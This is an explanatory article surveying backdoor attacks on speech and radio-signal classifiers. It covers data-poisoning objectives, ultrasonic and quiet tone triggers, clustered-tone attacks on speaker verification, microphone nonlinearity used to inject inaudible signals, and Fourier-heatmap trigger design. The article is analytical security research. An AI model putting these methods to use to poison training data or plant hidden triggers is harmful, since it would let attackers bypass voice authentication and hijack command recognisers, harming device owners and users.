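# Backdoor attacks on audio and radio-signal classifiers

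## How backdoors work, and how sound and radio signals reach a classifier

A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model then gives an answer the attacker picked beforehand, called the target label, but otherwise works as its owner expects. In a speech-command recogniser, the trigger might be a faint tone and the target label the word "off". In a radio receiver, the trigger might be a small rotation of the signal's phase and the target label a particular type of transmission. Backdoors are sometimes called Trojans, especially in the radio literature.

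The idea comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a single bright pixel in the corner of some handwritten digits, changed the labels of those images and trained an ordinary network on the mixture. They repeated this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of the images with the pixel. They then tested street signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored detector classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. A physical trigger also worked, at least in one photograph. They stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the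 detector classified the photographed sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### The training objective

Write $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the label. The attacker takes a subset $S$ of the $N$ training examples, applies a trigger function $T$ to each, and relabels them with the target $y_t$. The other examples, $D_{\text{clean}}$, keep their true labels $y$. Training then looks for

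$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} L(f_\theta(x),\,y) \;+\; \sum_{x\in S} L(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y_t)\right].$$

*Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective in much the same two-part form. $T$ can add something to the recording, such as a tone, or transform the whole recording, as a filter does.

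Minimizing one sum barely interferes with minimizing the other, because clean recordings do not contain the trigger and a network with some spare capacity can fit both. A small second sum is therefore often enough. Gu and colleagues explain this by imagining two networks side by side, one doing the normal task and the other detecting the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker usually cannot change the architecture, so training has to find weights that make one network do both jobs. In their street-sign model, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present.

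Relabelling poisoned examples leaves evidence, since anyone who plays the file can hear that the label is wrong. A clean-label attack alters examples but leaves their labels correct, typically using examples that already belong to the target class. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, call the ordinary attack, which relabels examples, "dirty-label".

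### A small worked example

Suppose a company has 10,000 recordings of ten command words, and an attacker poisons 2% of them. That is 200 files. The attacker adds the trigger to each, changes its label to "off", and the company trains on 9,800 untouched recordings and 200 altered ones. (This replaces the originals. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies instead, which would make it 200 files out of 10,200, or 1.96%.)

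The test set has 2,000 fresh recordings, 200 of each word. Without the trigger, the backdoored model gets 1,880 right, so its clean accuracy is 1,880/2,000 = 94.0%. A model the company trained on unpoisoned data gets 1,890 right, or 94.5%. The backdoor lowers clean accuracy by half a percentage point, which is too little to notice.

The attack success rate excludes the 200 recordings that really are "off". It is the fraction of the other 1,800 that the model classifies as "off" when the trigger is added. If the model does so for 1,710 of them, the rate is 1,710/1,800 = 95.0%.

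Not all researchers count this way. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) exclude the target class, as above, in *GDBack*, a recent attack on speaker identification, while Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) compute the rate on the entire test set in *Can You Hear It?*. In the example, that would add 200 easy successes and raise the rate to 1,910/2,000 = 95.5%. The difference matters little when the attack is strong, but it can mislead when the attack is weak, because a model with no backdoor would score about 10% on the whole set just by recognising "off" correctly. The attack success rate also means little on its own, because a broken classifier that answers "off" to everything scores 100%.

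### Who trains the model

In the data-poisoning setting, the attacker can only alter some of the training examples. The victim chooses the architecture and runs the training, and so minimises the objective above without knowing that its second sum exists. Xiong and colleagues work in this setting, altering 5% of the data without access to the model. Koffas and colleagues argue that the setting is realistic because volunteers on the internet both record and check many speech datasets.

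In the outsourced-training setting, the attacker runs the training. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a dataset and a network design to a training service, tests the returned weights on held-out data, and accepts them if accuracy is high enough. The attacker can do anything that passes this test, including changing the loss function, optimising the trigger together with the weights, or setting weights by hand. In a variant of this setting, the user downloads a pre-trained model and adapts it. When Gu and colleagues retrained the upper layers of their backdoored American traffic-sign network on Swedish signs, the new model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, so part of the backdoor had survived.

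An attack success rate from one setting is therefore poor evidence about the other. It also doesn't show how often an outsider can reach either position. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) examined commercial voice-control systems and concluded that lack of access significantly complicates backdoor attacks in practice. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) lists outsourcing as one way an attacker can gain access.

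Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples. To make an adversarial example, the attacker takes an honestly trained $f$ and searches for a small change $\sigma$, with $\|\sigma\|\le\epsilon$, such that $f(x+\sigma)\neq f(x)$. The change has to exploit weaknesses the model already has. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the pattern first, and training then fits the model to it. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial inputs to bugs in a non-malicious program. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixes those bugs, because neural networks are meant to respond to particular properties of their input.

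Several reviews cover backdoor attacks on voice systems. *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (Yan, Lan and Yan, 2023) is the one devoted to the subject. Its 2024 journal version classifies the attacks, gives criteria for judging them and discusses which defences from other fields would transfer. Kamel and colleagues review backdoors alongside deepfakes and other threats to voice authentication, and complain that audio poisoning research has no standard benchmarks or threat models. Their table of results needs some care because it credits ultrasonic triggers to a 2022 attack by Cai and colleagues, although Koffas and colleagues had described one in 2021.

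### From sound to features

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. The resulting list of numbers is the waveform. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 measurements a second (16 kHz).

The list can represent only frequencies below half the sampling rate, which at 16 kHz means below 8 kHz. The filter ahead of the converter removes any higher tone. Without a filter, the tone appears at a false lower frequency (a 21 kHz tone would appear at 5 kHz). The sampling rate therefore limits which triggers are possible. Koffas and colleagues wanted a 21 kHz trigger tone, which is above human hearing and requires a sampling rate above 42 kHz. Their speech files were sampled at 16 kHz, so they first converted the whole dataset to 44.1 kHz. Conversion cannot restore frequencies missing from the original files, so the trigger sat in a band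 that was otherwise practically empty.

Some models take the waveform directly. Most of the older ones, and many current ones, take a spectrogram, a two-dimensional array showing how strong each frequency is in each short stretch of time. The usual tool is the short-time Fourier transform. It cuts the waveform $x$ into overlapping frames of $M$ points, one every $H$ points, fades each frame at its edges with a window $w$, and measures its frequency content:

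$$X[m,k]=\sum_{n=0}^{M-1} w[n]\,x[n+mH]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/M}.$$

Here $m$ numbers the frames and $k$ the frequencies. The spectrogram is the magnitude $|X[m,k]|$, often squared or on a logarithmic scale.

Take one second at 16 kHz, with frames of 256 points and a step of 128. The first frame starts at point 0 and the last one that fits starts at point 15,744, which gives $(16{,}000-256)/128+1=124$ frames. Each frame yields 256 complex values, but for a real-valued signal the upper half mirrors the lower, leaving $256/2+1=129$ distinct frequency bins, 62.5 Hz apart. So the classifier receives an array of 124 by 129, or 15,996 numbers. (Software that pads the ends of the recording produces a frame or two more.)

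A 20-millisecond click affects four or five of the 124 frames, across many frequencies, while a steady tone affects every frame but only a few of the 129 bins. An attacker who designs a pattern directly in the array still has to find a sound that produces it. This is not always possible, because overlapping frames share half their points and cannot vary independently.

Many speech systems compress further, to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The program adds up the energy in overlapping bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing divides them. It takes the logarithm of each band's energy, then applies a cosine transform to get a short description of the spectrum's overall shape. Koffas and colleagues used 40 bands and frames of 25 milliseconds, with a step of 10 milliseconds. One second of audio then becomes 98 frames of at most 40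 numbers each, so at most 3,920 numbers in place of 44,100 samples. The compression discards fine detail, so it can also remove a trigger made only of fine detail.

A command recogniser uses the features to pick a word. Speaker identification uses them to pick one person from a fixed list, so the target label is a name on that list. Speaker verification is harder for an attacker to target because it checks a voice against a claimed identity, and customers who enrol after training may not appear in the training data, which leaves no obvious target label. In Kamel and colleagues' table, the one attack on verification that uses a cluster of different triggers reached 63.5% with 15% of the data poisoned, whereas every other backdoor with a result has a reported peak above 95%.

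### From radio wave to IQ samples

A radio transmitter sends information by varying the strength and timing of a fast oscillation, the carrier, whose frequency is $f_c$. Any such signal has the form

$$r(t)=I(t)\cos(2\pi f_c t)-Q(t)\sin(2\pi f_c t),$$

where $I$ (in-phase) and $Q$ (quadrature) change far more slowly than the carrier. The receiver removes the carrier and records the pair $(I,Q)$ at regular intervals. These are IQ samples, and it is convenient to treat each as one complex number $z=I+iQ$. Its length $\sqrt{I^2+Q^2}$ is the signal's amplitude and its angle is the phase. The sample $3+4i$, for instance, has amplitude 5 and phase about 53 degrees. A quarter turn makes it $-4+3i$, with the same amplitude. A trigger can therefore change the phase of a radio signal and leave its power exactly as it was.

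The classifier usually gets the real and imaginary parts of the IQ samples as two rows of numbers. *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019), which describes an early radio backdoor, uses a public dataset where each example has 128 IQ samples, or 256 numbers. The dataset covers 11 modulation types at 20 signal-to-noise ratios, from −20 to 18 decibels, with 1,000 examples for each combination.

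That dataset is used for modulation classification, which means identifying the scheme by which a signal encodes its data. One scheme switches between two phases, another among four, and another among 16 combinations of amplitude and phase. Each produces a different pattern of points in the complex plane. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (2023) notes that receivers need this classification when a transmitter changes schemes to suit conditions. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu also consider a system that admits only signals of one permitted type, which gives an attacker a reason to want a signal misclassified.

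RF fingerprinting identifies the transmitter itself. Two radios of the same model, sending the same bits, differ slightly because their parts do: an oscillator runs a little fast, or the I and Q branches are not quite balanced. Hazan, Paryanti and Shlezinger (2026), in *From Identification to Discovery*, write the signal received from transmitter $i$ as

$$y(t;i)=h(t)*F_i(s(t))+n(t).$$

Here $s$ is the intended signal, $F_i$ the distortion specific to that transmitter, $h$ the effect of the path through the air, $n$ noise, and $*$ convolution, which adds up delayed and scaled copies of the signal. Only $F_i$ identifies the device, while the other terms change with place and time. The receiver also adds imperfections, so the fingerprint in the data depends on both radios, as *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) shows for the balance between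 the I and Q branches. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) lists channel and receiver effects among the main difficulties of the field.

### Why a sticker does not carry over

A sticker on a stop sign covers what is underneath. It moves with the sign, and Gu and colleagues could use the marked outlines in their dataset to put it in the right place at the right scale. Sounds and radio waves do not cover each other. They add. If someone speaks while a loudspeaker plays a trigger $g$, the microphone picks up

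$$y(t)=(h_s*s)(t)+(h_g*g)(t-\tau)+n(t),$$

with the speech $s$ still fully present. The same equation describes two radio transmitters and one antenna. The two signals travel by different paths, $h_s$ and $h_g$, and each path filters what passes along it. In a room, that filtering includes echoes from the walls.

The delay $\tau$ is the other problem. Each metre of air delays sound by about 3 milliseconds, or 47 samples at 16 kHz, and an attacker can rarely predict to the sample when a person will start to speak. A trigger that the model learned at one position in a recording may therefore arrive at another. Radio signals are even more sensitive to distance. At 2.4 GHz, a frequency Wi-Fi uses, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so moving the transmitter 3 centimetres further away shifts the phase of every received sample by nearly a quarter of a cycle unless the receiver corrects for it.

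An experiment that adds the trigger to a stored file sets $\tau$ to a known value, makes both paths perfect and adds no new noise.

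## Fixed tones and ultrasonic triggers

The simplest audio trigger is a fixed signal $g$, such as a pure tone, that the attacker adds to the waveform, so that $T(x)=x+g$. Speech rarely holds one frequency steadily, so a network easily learns to detect a tone. To hide the tone from listeners, an attacker can make it very quiet or raise its frequency above the range of human hearing.

### One tone for each group of voices

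Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, used quiet tones against speaker verification. Training a verification system produces a feature extractor $f_\theta$, which turns a recording into a vector. Recordings of one person should land close together, and recordings of different people far apart. When a customer enrols, the system averages the vectors of that person's $n$ recordings:

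$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_\theta(x_i).$$

The system later accepts a recording $x$ if $s(f_\theta(x),v)>T$, where $s$ measures the similarity of two vectors, often as the cosine of the angle between them, and $T$ is here a threshold. Because customers can enrol after training, an attacker who trains the model to associate a tone with "speaker 212" can get in only as speaker 212, who may not have an account.

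An attacker could instead add the same tone to recordings of every training speaker, aiming to make it match everybody. Zhai and colleagues tested this as a baseline. It worked badly, as they had predicted, because the tone has to pull all the speakers' vectors together while the loss function pushes them apart. Either the vectors stay separate and the tone does nothing, or they move together and the model can no longer distinguish between people. On TIMIT, a set of 630 people reading ten sentences each, the attack success rate was 0% for both networks they tried. On 500 speakers from VoxCeleb, a set drawn from YouTube videos, one network reached only 2.5%. The other reached 99.5%, but its equal error rate (the average of wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections) rose from 12.0% to 21.1%, so the attack had largely broken the model.

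Their own method is easier for the network to learn. They ran the training recordings through an existing, clean feature extractor, averaged the vectors for each speaker, and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the speakers into 20 groups of similar voices. They gave each group a tone at a different frequency. Voices within a group are already close together in the vector space, so the network needs to change little to associate a tone with that region. Someone who enrols later will probably sound like one of the training speakers, so their voice may fall near one of the 20 regions. The attacker doesn't know which, so they try all 20 tones in turn.

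The tones were 45 decibels quieter than the loudest short stretch of speech, or about 1/180 of its amplitude. The attacker altered 15% of the training data.

| Network and dataset | Equal error rate, clean model | Equal error rate, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% | 5.3% | 63.5% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% | 4.0% | 47.3% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% | 13.0% | 52.0% |
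| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% | 15.7% | 45.0% |

Clean models accepted at least one of the tones for between 0% and 4% of enrolments, so the backdoor is real. Zhai and colleagues describe the error rates as on par with those of clean models. That is fair for three of the rows, but an owner might well notice a rise from 11.3% to 15.7%.

The success rates count an enrolment as breached if any of the 20 tones is accepted, but many real systems lock an account after a few failures. If only one tone works for a given customer, an attacker trying three tones in random order would find it 15% of the time, and the 63.5% success rate would fall to roughly 10%. Using more groups raised the success rate with little effect on the error rate, but it also requires more attempts.

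*A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (2023) similarly objects to having to try every trigger, and proposes training the model to accept a single identity as a match for an arbitrary speaker. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) instead target particular speakers. They use the training speaker whose voice is most similar to the victim's as a stand-in, with success rates of up to 90% when the two voices are very close. Unlike Zhai and colleagues' attack, this requires a sample of the victim's voice.

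### A tone too high to hear

A tone at −45 decibels is faint, but someone in a quiet room may still hear it. Koffas and colleagues used an ultrasonic tone at 21 kHz instead, and attacked command recognisers rather than speaker verification. They used two versions of Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings of single words. One version had ten words (21,312 files, target "off") and the other had 30 (58,252 files, target "on").

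They varied the trigger's length, position and continuity. Short triggers lasted 20, 40, 60 or 80 milliseconds, and long ones lasted 250, 500, 750 or 1,000. They placed the trigger at the beginning, middle or end of the recording. It was either continuous or split into five equal pulses spread over the one-second recording. They tested these triggers on a small convolutional network with about 285,000 parameters, a large one with about 6 million, and an LSTM (a network that reads the frames in order) with an attention layer and about 181,000 parameters. They ran each experiment 15 times.

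For the convolutional networks, 200 poisoned files brought the attack success rate close to its maximum, even with a 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the recording. That is about 0.5% of the 30-word training data and about 1.5% of the ten-word data. Koffas and colleagues had to use 80 or fewer poisoned files to see differences between triggers, at most 0.59% of the smaller set and 0.21% of the larger. Long triggers still worked well with only 20. The headline result, a 100% attack success rate with under 1% of the data poisoned, comes from combinations like these and doesn't hold for every trigger and network.

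Splitting a short trigger into pulses made the attack on the small convolutional network much more effective, likely because the pulses overlap more feature frames. A single 20-millisecond tone overlaps four or five of the 98 frames, while five 4-millisecond pulses contain the same amount of tone but overlap about 14. Short triggers worked worst on that network in the middle of the recording, probably because the tone there coincides with the spoken word. Position did not matter for long triggers.

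The LSTM was harder to backdoor. Its attention layer did not pick out a 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the recording when 200 files were poisoned. The LSTM responded best to scattered pulses or, among continuous tones, to one at the end. In most of the LSTM experiments, Koffas and colleagues used up to 160 poisoned files, about 1.2% of the training data in the ten-word set.

Clean accuracy hardly changed in most cases. The small network scored 90.13% on ten words without the backdoor and 90.14% with 80 poisoned files. The largest drop was in the large network on 30 words, from 95.14% to 93.52%, but it may be partly due to chance because individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

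These figures are a poor measure of how well networks learn ultrasonic patterns in general, because the converted files were almost empty above 8 kHz. If the 40 frequency bands covered the full range up to 22 kHz, about ten of them held almost nothing in any clean file. On a logarithmic scale, even a faint tone in those bands produces a very large change. Recordings originally made at 44.1 kHz would contain some breath noise, clatter and electrical hiss above 8 kHz, so a weak tone would stand out less.

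### The test on an Android phone

Koffas and colleagues also tested the attack through the air. They put the small backdoored network into a speech-command app on a Huawei P9 Lite, changed the app's audio processing to match their features, and played the one-second trigger from a laptop and from inexpensive home-cinema speakers. The phone lay next to the source or 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres away. They ran each experiment 15 times, in silence and while someone spoke the nine non-target words.

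The backdoor worked reliably only in silence. The attack success rate was above 80% with the home-cinema speakers at distances up to a metre, but with the laptop it was high only when the phone was touching the laptop. When someone spoke at a normal volume, the tone was too weak to override the word. The attack worked better when the person spoke softly or away from the phone.

So the attacker could make the phone report "off" when nobody had spoken, but could not reliably turn a spoken "yes" into "off". This is a weaker attack than the one in the digital experiments, where the trigger changed the label of spoken words. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) cite the phone test as evidence that the attack is effective, but do not mention that the trigger succeeded in silence.

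At high volume, Koffas and colleagues could hear a slight click at the start of the trigger tone. A tone that switches on abruptly spreads some energy into lower, audible frequencies.

### What the recording hardware does to ultrasound

Sound passes through several components designed for the audible range before it reaches the classifier. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) describes the usual chain: a transducer that turns pressure into voltage, an amplifier, a low-pass filter that cuts off at around 20 kHz, and a converter that samples at 44.1 or 48 kHz. This kind of filter does not cut off sharply, so part of a 21 kHz tone can get through. Koffas and colleagues used a spectrum-analysis app to confirm that their phone recorded the tone.

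A system that samples at 16 kHz is different. Its filter removes the 21 kHz tone completely. The false 5 kHz tone that appears without a filter follows from the arithmetic of sampling:

$$\cos\!\left(2\pi\cdot 21{,}000\,\frac{n}{16{,}000}\right)=\cos\!\left(2\pi n+2\pi\cdot 5{,}000\,\frac{n}{16{,}000}\right)=\cos\!\left(2\pi\cdot 5{,}000\,\frac{n}{16{,}000}\right).$$

The phases of the two tones differ by a whole number of turns at each sample, so the tones are indistinguishable after sampling. A model whose backdoor responds to energy at 21 kHz is unlikely to respond to the false tone that sampling produces.

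Audio sampled at 16 kHz cannot carry an ultrasonic trigger, which rules the attack out for a large share of speech systems. Bartolini and colleagues give 16 kHz as the default rate of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that 16 kHz is the preferred rate for speech recognition, but say that public speech-to-text services accept higher rates. A service that accepts a 44.1 kHz file may still convert it to 16 kHz before passing it to the model, which would remove the trigger.

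### Ultrasound that becomes audible inside the microphone

There is another way in, which relies on a flaw in the microphone. An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the sound pressure. A real one adds a small term proportional to the square. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model it as

$$s_{\text{out}}(t)=A\,s_{\text{in}}(t)+B\,s_{\text{in}}(t)^2,$$

with $B$ much less important than $A$ at ordinary volumes. Suppose a loudspeaker plays two tones of amplitude $a$, at $f_1=31$ kHz and $f_2=30$ kHz. Squaring their sum gives

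$$a^2+\frac{a^2}{2}\big[\cos(2\pi\cdot 2f_1t)+\cos(2\pi\cdot 2f_2t)\big]+a^2\cos\!\big(2\pi(f_1+f_2)t\big)+a^2\cos\!\big(2\pi(f_1-f_2)t\big).$$

The result contains a constant and tones at 62, 60, 61 and 1 kHz. The low-pass filter removes the three high ones along with the original pair, but the 1 kHz tone passes. A person in the room hears nothing, since the 1 kHz tone exists only in the microphone's electrical signal. (A loudspeaker driven hard enough has the same flaw, and can then produce the tone audibly.)

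This works because the transducer and amplifier square the signal before it reaches the filter, so the tone arrives there at an ordinary speech frequency. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on two common types of microphone. They sent a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier and found a 2 kHz component in the output of both.

The difference tone has amplitude $Ba^2$, so halving the ultrasound's amplitude cuts the recorded tone's amplitude to a quarter. Song and Mittal sent whole spoken commands this way, and their range to a phone grew from 2.2 metres at 9.2 watts to 3.5 metres at 23.7 watts. At 18.7 watts, the commands worked in 50 of 50 attempts on an Android phone 3 metres away and in 40 of 50 on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. Both were 2017 devices without a backdoor.

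In *The Silent Manipulator* (2023), Zheng, Li and colleagues applied the effect to backdoors. Bartolini and colleagues explain that the triggers in the training files imitate what a microphone picks up when someone plays the chosen ultrasonic signal, and are not ultrasonic themselves. Wen and colleagues summarise the method less exactly, as injecting an inaudible ultrasonic trigger into the samples.

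The square-law model shows why that should work. Let $s$ be the speech and $u$ the ultrasound. The microphone produces

$$A(s+u)+B(s+u)^2=As+Au+Bs^2+2Bsu+Bu^2.$$

If $u$ is high enough in frequency, the filter removes $Au$ and $2Bsu$ because both lie above the audible range. $Bs^2$ is small for speech at normal volume. The recording is therefore approximately $As+B[u^2]_{\text{low}}$, where the last term is the low-frequency part of $Bu^2$. This is speech plus a fixed audible-band signal, the same kind of additive trigger described at the start of this section. An attacker who knows roughly what that signal is can add it directly to 16 kHz training files.

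The drawback is that the trigger is inaudible only when the attacker plays it. In the training files, it is within the range of human hearing, so a careful listener might find it. Koffas and colleagues' 21 kHz tone is inaudible both in the training files and when played.

A backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can inject entire commands by ultrasound. An injected command competes with whatever the user is saying, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a random voice will not pass a wake-word check tied to the owner's voice. A backdoor trigger does not have to sound like speech or like anyone in particular, and it can change how the model interprets the owner's own words.

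### The low-pass filter objection

Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, claim that the 21 kHz trigger "cannot pass through low-pass filters" and so cannot work in a physical attack, but they did not test this. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FlowMur*, more cautiously describe the attack as vulnerable to filters that speech recognition systems commonly use. Koffas and colleagues had already conceded that a low-pass filter could defeat it.

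The 2024 claim is right about most speech recognisers, which use audio sampled at 16 kHz. It doesn't hold for all equipment, because a phone recorded the tone and the backdoor activated. That result covers only one handset, running an app that its testers had modified.

| Recording system | 21 kHz tone | 30 and 31 kHz tones together |
|---|---|---|
| 44.1 or 48 kHz, with a filter that lets some 21 kHz through | Recorded at 21 kHz | Recorded as 1 kHz |
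| 16 kHz, with a proper filter | Removed | Recorded as 1 kHz |
| 16 kHz, with no filter | Recorded as a false 5 kHz tone | Recorded as 1 kHz, with other false tones |

The right-hand column applies when the microphone is non-linear enough and the ultrasound is loud enough to exploit that non-linearity. Under those conditions, the filter objection does not apply to *The Silent Manipulator*. The 2024 paper acknowledges that commodity microphones can pick up speech sent by ultrasound. Its objection to that method is that ultrasound fades quickly in air and the attacker needs a special loudspeaker.

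Lan and colleagues further object that the 21 kHz attack requires the attacker to modify the entire training set. This is true of the published experiment, which converted every file to 44.1 kHz, and Koffas and colleagues say that lower-rate data would require it. With a dataset already recorded at 44.1 kHz, however, the attacker could add a few files containing the tone. Lan and colleagues also object that the trigger must be at a fixed position. This matters for a 20-millisecond pulse, but much less for the one-second tone in the phone test, which was as long as the clips the app analysed.

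The 2024 paper uses triggers below 8 kHz instead of ultrasound. An ordinary loudspeaker can play them, and they are quieter than the background noise.

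## Inaudible triggers in the frequency domain of a spectrogram

A faint trigger works only if the network can still learn it. Koffas and colleagues make their tone learnable by putting it in an otherwise empty frequency band. In their 2024 attack, Zhang and colleagues work below 8 kHz, where there is already speech and background noise. They measure which patterns a trained network is most sensitive to, then build a very quiet sound from them.

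### A spectrum of the spectrogram

Their spectrograms have 124 time frames and 129 frequency bins, the size calculated earlier for one second of sound at 16 kHz. Zhang and colleagues treat this array $S[m,k]$ as a picture and apply a second Fourier transform to it, this time in two dimensions:

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{123}\sum_{k=0}^{128} S[m,k]\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{124}+\frac{vk}{129}\right)}.$$

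Each pair $(u,v)$ stands for a pattern of parallel stripes covering the whole spectrogram, with $u$ cycles along the time axis and $v$ cycles along the frequency axis. The magnitude $|F(u,v)|$ gives the strength of the stripes, and the phase gives their position. Any spectrogram of this size is a sum of 15,996 such components. Zhang and colleagues call the result a second-order spectrogram because it comes from taking a spectrum twice.

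Second-order frequency describes the stripes that make up the spectrogram image, not the pitch of the sound. A low second-order frequency means a few wide stripes, and a high one means many narrow stripes, which an image needs to have sharp edges. A steady tone, for example, appears in the spectrogram as a thin horizontal line with a sharp edge above and below, so it contains high second-order frequencies. Raising the tone from 500 Hz to 6,000 Hz moves the line up the image, which changes the phases of $F$ but not the magnitudes, so the two tones look the same in a plot of $|F|$. A hum that stutters 30 times a second has strong components near $u=30$, however low its pitch.

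### How little of the picture a network needs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such components could work as triggers. They trained a command recogniser on complete spectrograms of ten words, including "yes", "no", "stop" and "bird". At test time they deleted most of the second-order components, keeping only some of the highest or some of the lowest, and recorded the average peak amplitude of the remaining sound.

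| Components kept | Accuracy, highest frequencies | Peak amplitude | Accuracy, lowest frequencies | Peak amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 46.1% | 0.031 | 21.2% | 0.005 |
| 2% | 51.7% | 0.098 | 44.0% | 0.011 |
| 5% | 57.1% | 0.130 | 57.9% | 0.015 |
| 7.5% | 61.7% | 0.164 | 67.7% | 0.020 |
| 10% | 66.8% | 0.196 | 72.9% | 0.026 |
| All | 88.9% | 0.362 | 88.9% | 0.362 |

Given only 0.5% of the components (about 80 of 15,996), the model still recognised 46.1% of the words, compared with 10% by guessing. The remaining sound had less than a tenth of the original amplitude. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a network can use very quiet patterns, and that these might therefore serve as triggers.

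Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) reported a similar result for images in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They trained and tested classifiers on heavily filtered photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The models reached over 50% accuracy using high-frequency detail that people could barely see.

In the audio test, low second-order frequencies overtake high ones once 5% of the training data is poisoned, and they do so at a much lower amplitude, so the test doesn't show that high frequencies make the best quiet triggers. At an amplitude of about 0.03, the model scored 46.1% with high frequencies and 72.9% with low ones. This is a little surprising, because low frequencies hold most of the energy in an ordinary photograph, and one might expect them to be the louder part here too. Zhang and colleagues do not comment on it. It matters little for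 the attack, which picks components by sensitivity rather than by frequency.

In a second preliminary test, they added the high-frequency components of a recorded footstep to 5% of the training recordings and labelled those recordings "no". The trained classifier then labelled a recording of "bed" as "no" when it contained the same components. They give no success rate, and say it may not be high because they had not chosen the components carefully.

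### The Fourier heatmap

To choose better, Zhang and colleagues adapt a tool that Yin and colleagues had used on image classifiers. The tool adds a faint set of stripes to the input, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this for every possible set of stripes.

Let $U_{(j,k)}$ be an array the same size as the spectrogram, containing only the stripes for component $(j,k)$ and scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. Its two-dimensional transform has at most two non-zero entries. There are two because a pattern of real numbers always has a mirror-image partner in its transform. For each recording $x_i$, the attacker computes

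$$\tilde S_i^{(j,k)}=S(x_i)+r\,v\,U_{(j,k)},$$

where $v$ here sets the strength of the stripes and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. With $v=1$, the typical change to each cell of the spectrogram is only $1/\sqrt{15{,}996}$, or about 0.008. The component's score is the average change in the output:

$$H_{(j,k)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|Z(S(x_i))-Z(\tilde S_i^{(j,k)})\big\|.$$

$Z$ is the network's list of raw scores for the possible answers, before it converts them to probabilities. Yin and colleagues recorded the error rate instead. Raw scores are more sensitive, since they register a disturbance too small to change the answer. (As printed in the 2024 paper, the second formula also sums over $j$ and $k$, which would give every component the same score, but the surrounding text describes a separate score for each.)

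The array of scores is the Fourier heatmap. Components come in mirrored pairs, so a spectrogram of this size has 7,999 distinct ones to test, and each test requires running the network on every recording. This takes a lot of computation, but the attacker only has to do it once.

The attacker then keeps the top 5%. For a 124 by 129 spectrogram that is about 800 components.

Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, had already built image triggers from the most sensitive components of a Fourier heatmap. They also compared these with random and least sensitive components, a control that the audio paper lacks. With 1% of ImageNet poisoned, the most sensitive components gave an attack success rate of 87.7%. Two random selections gave 53.9% and 56.9%, and two selections of the least sensitive components gave 22.6% and 0.3%. At 2%,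 the advantage was less clear because one of the least sensitive selections reached 92.8%, though it altered the images far more. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 5% of their data in the main experiments, so a randomly chosen pattern might also have had a high success rate there.

Earlier image triggers often stand out in the frequency domain. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) examined eight of them in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* and found that all left strong high-frequency traces, which allowed a detector to recognise 98.5% of triggered images.

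### From the heatmap to a sound

To make the trigger, Zhang and colleagues start with a second-order spectrum whose magnitudes and phases are all zero. They then set the magnitude of each selected component to a positive number $a$, which can differ between components. A two-dimensional inverse transform turns this into a spectrogram, and an ordinary inverse transform turns the spectrogram into a waveform $\tau$. The attacker adjusts $a$ until they consider the sound inaudible.

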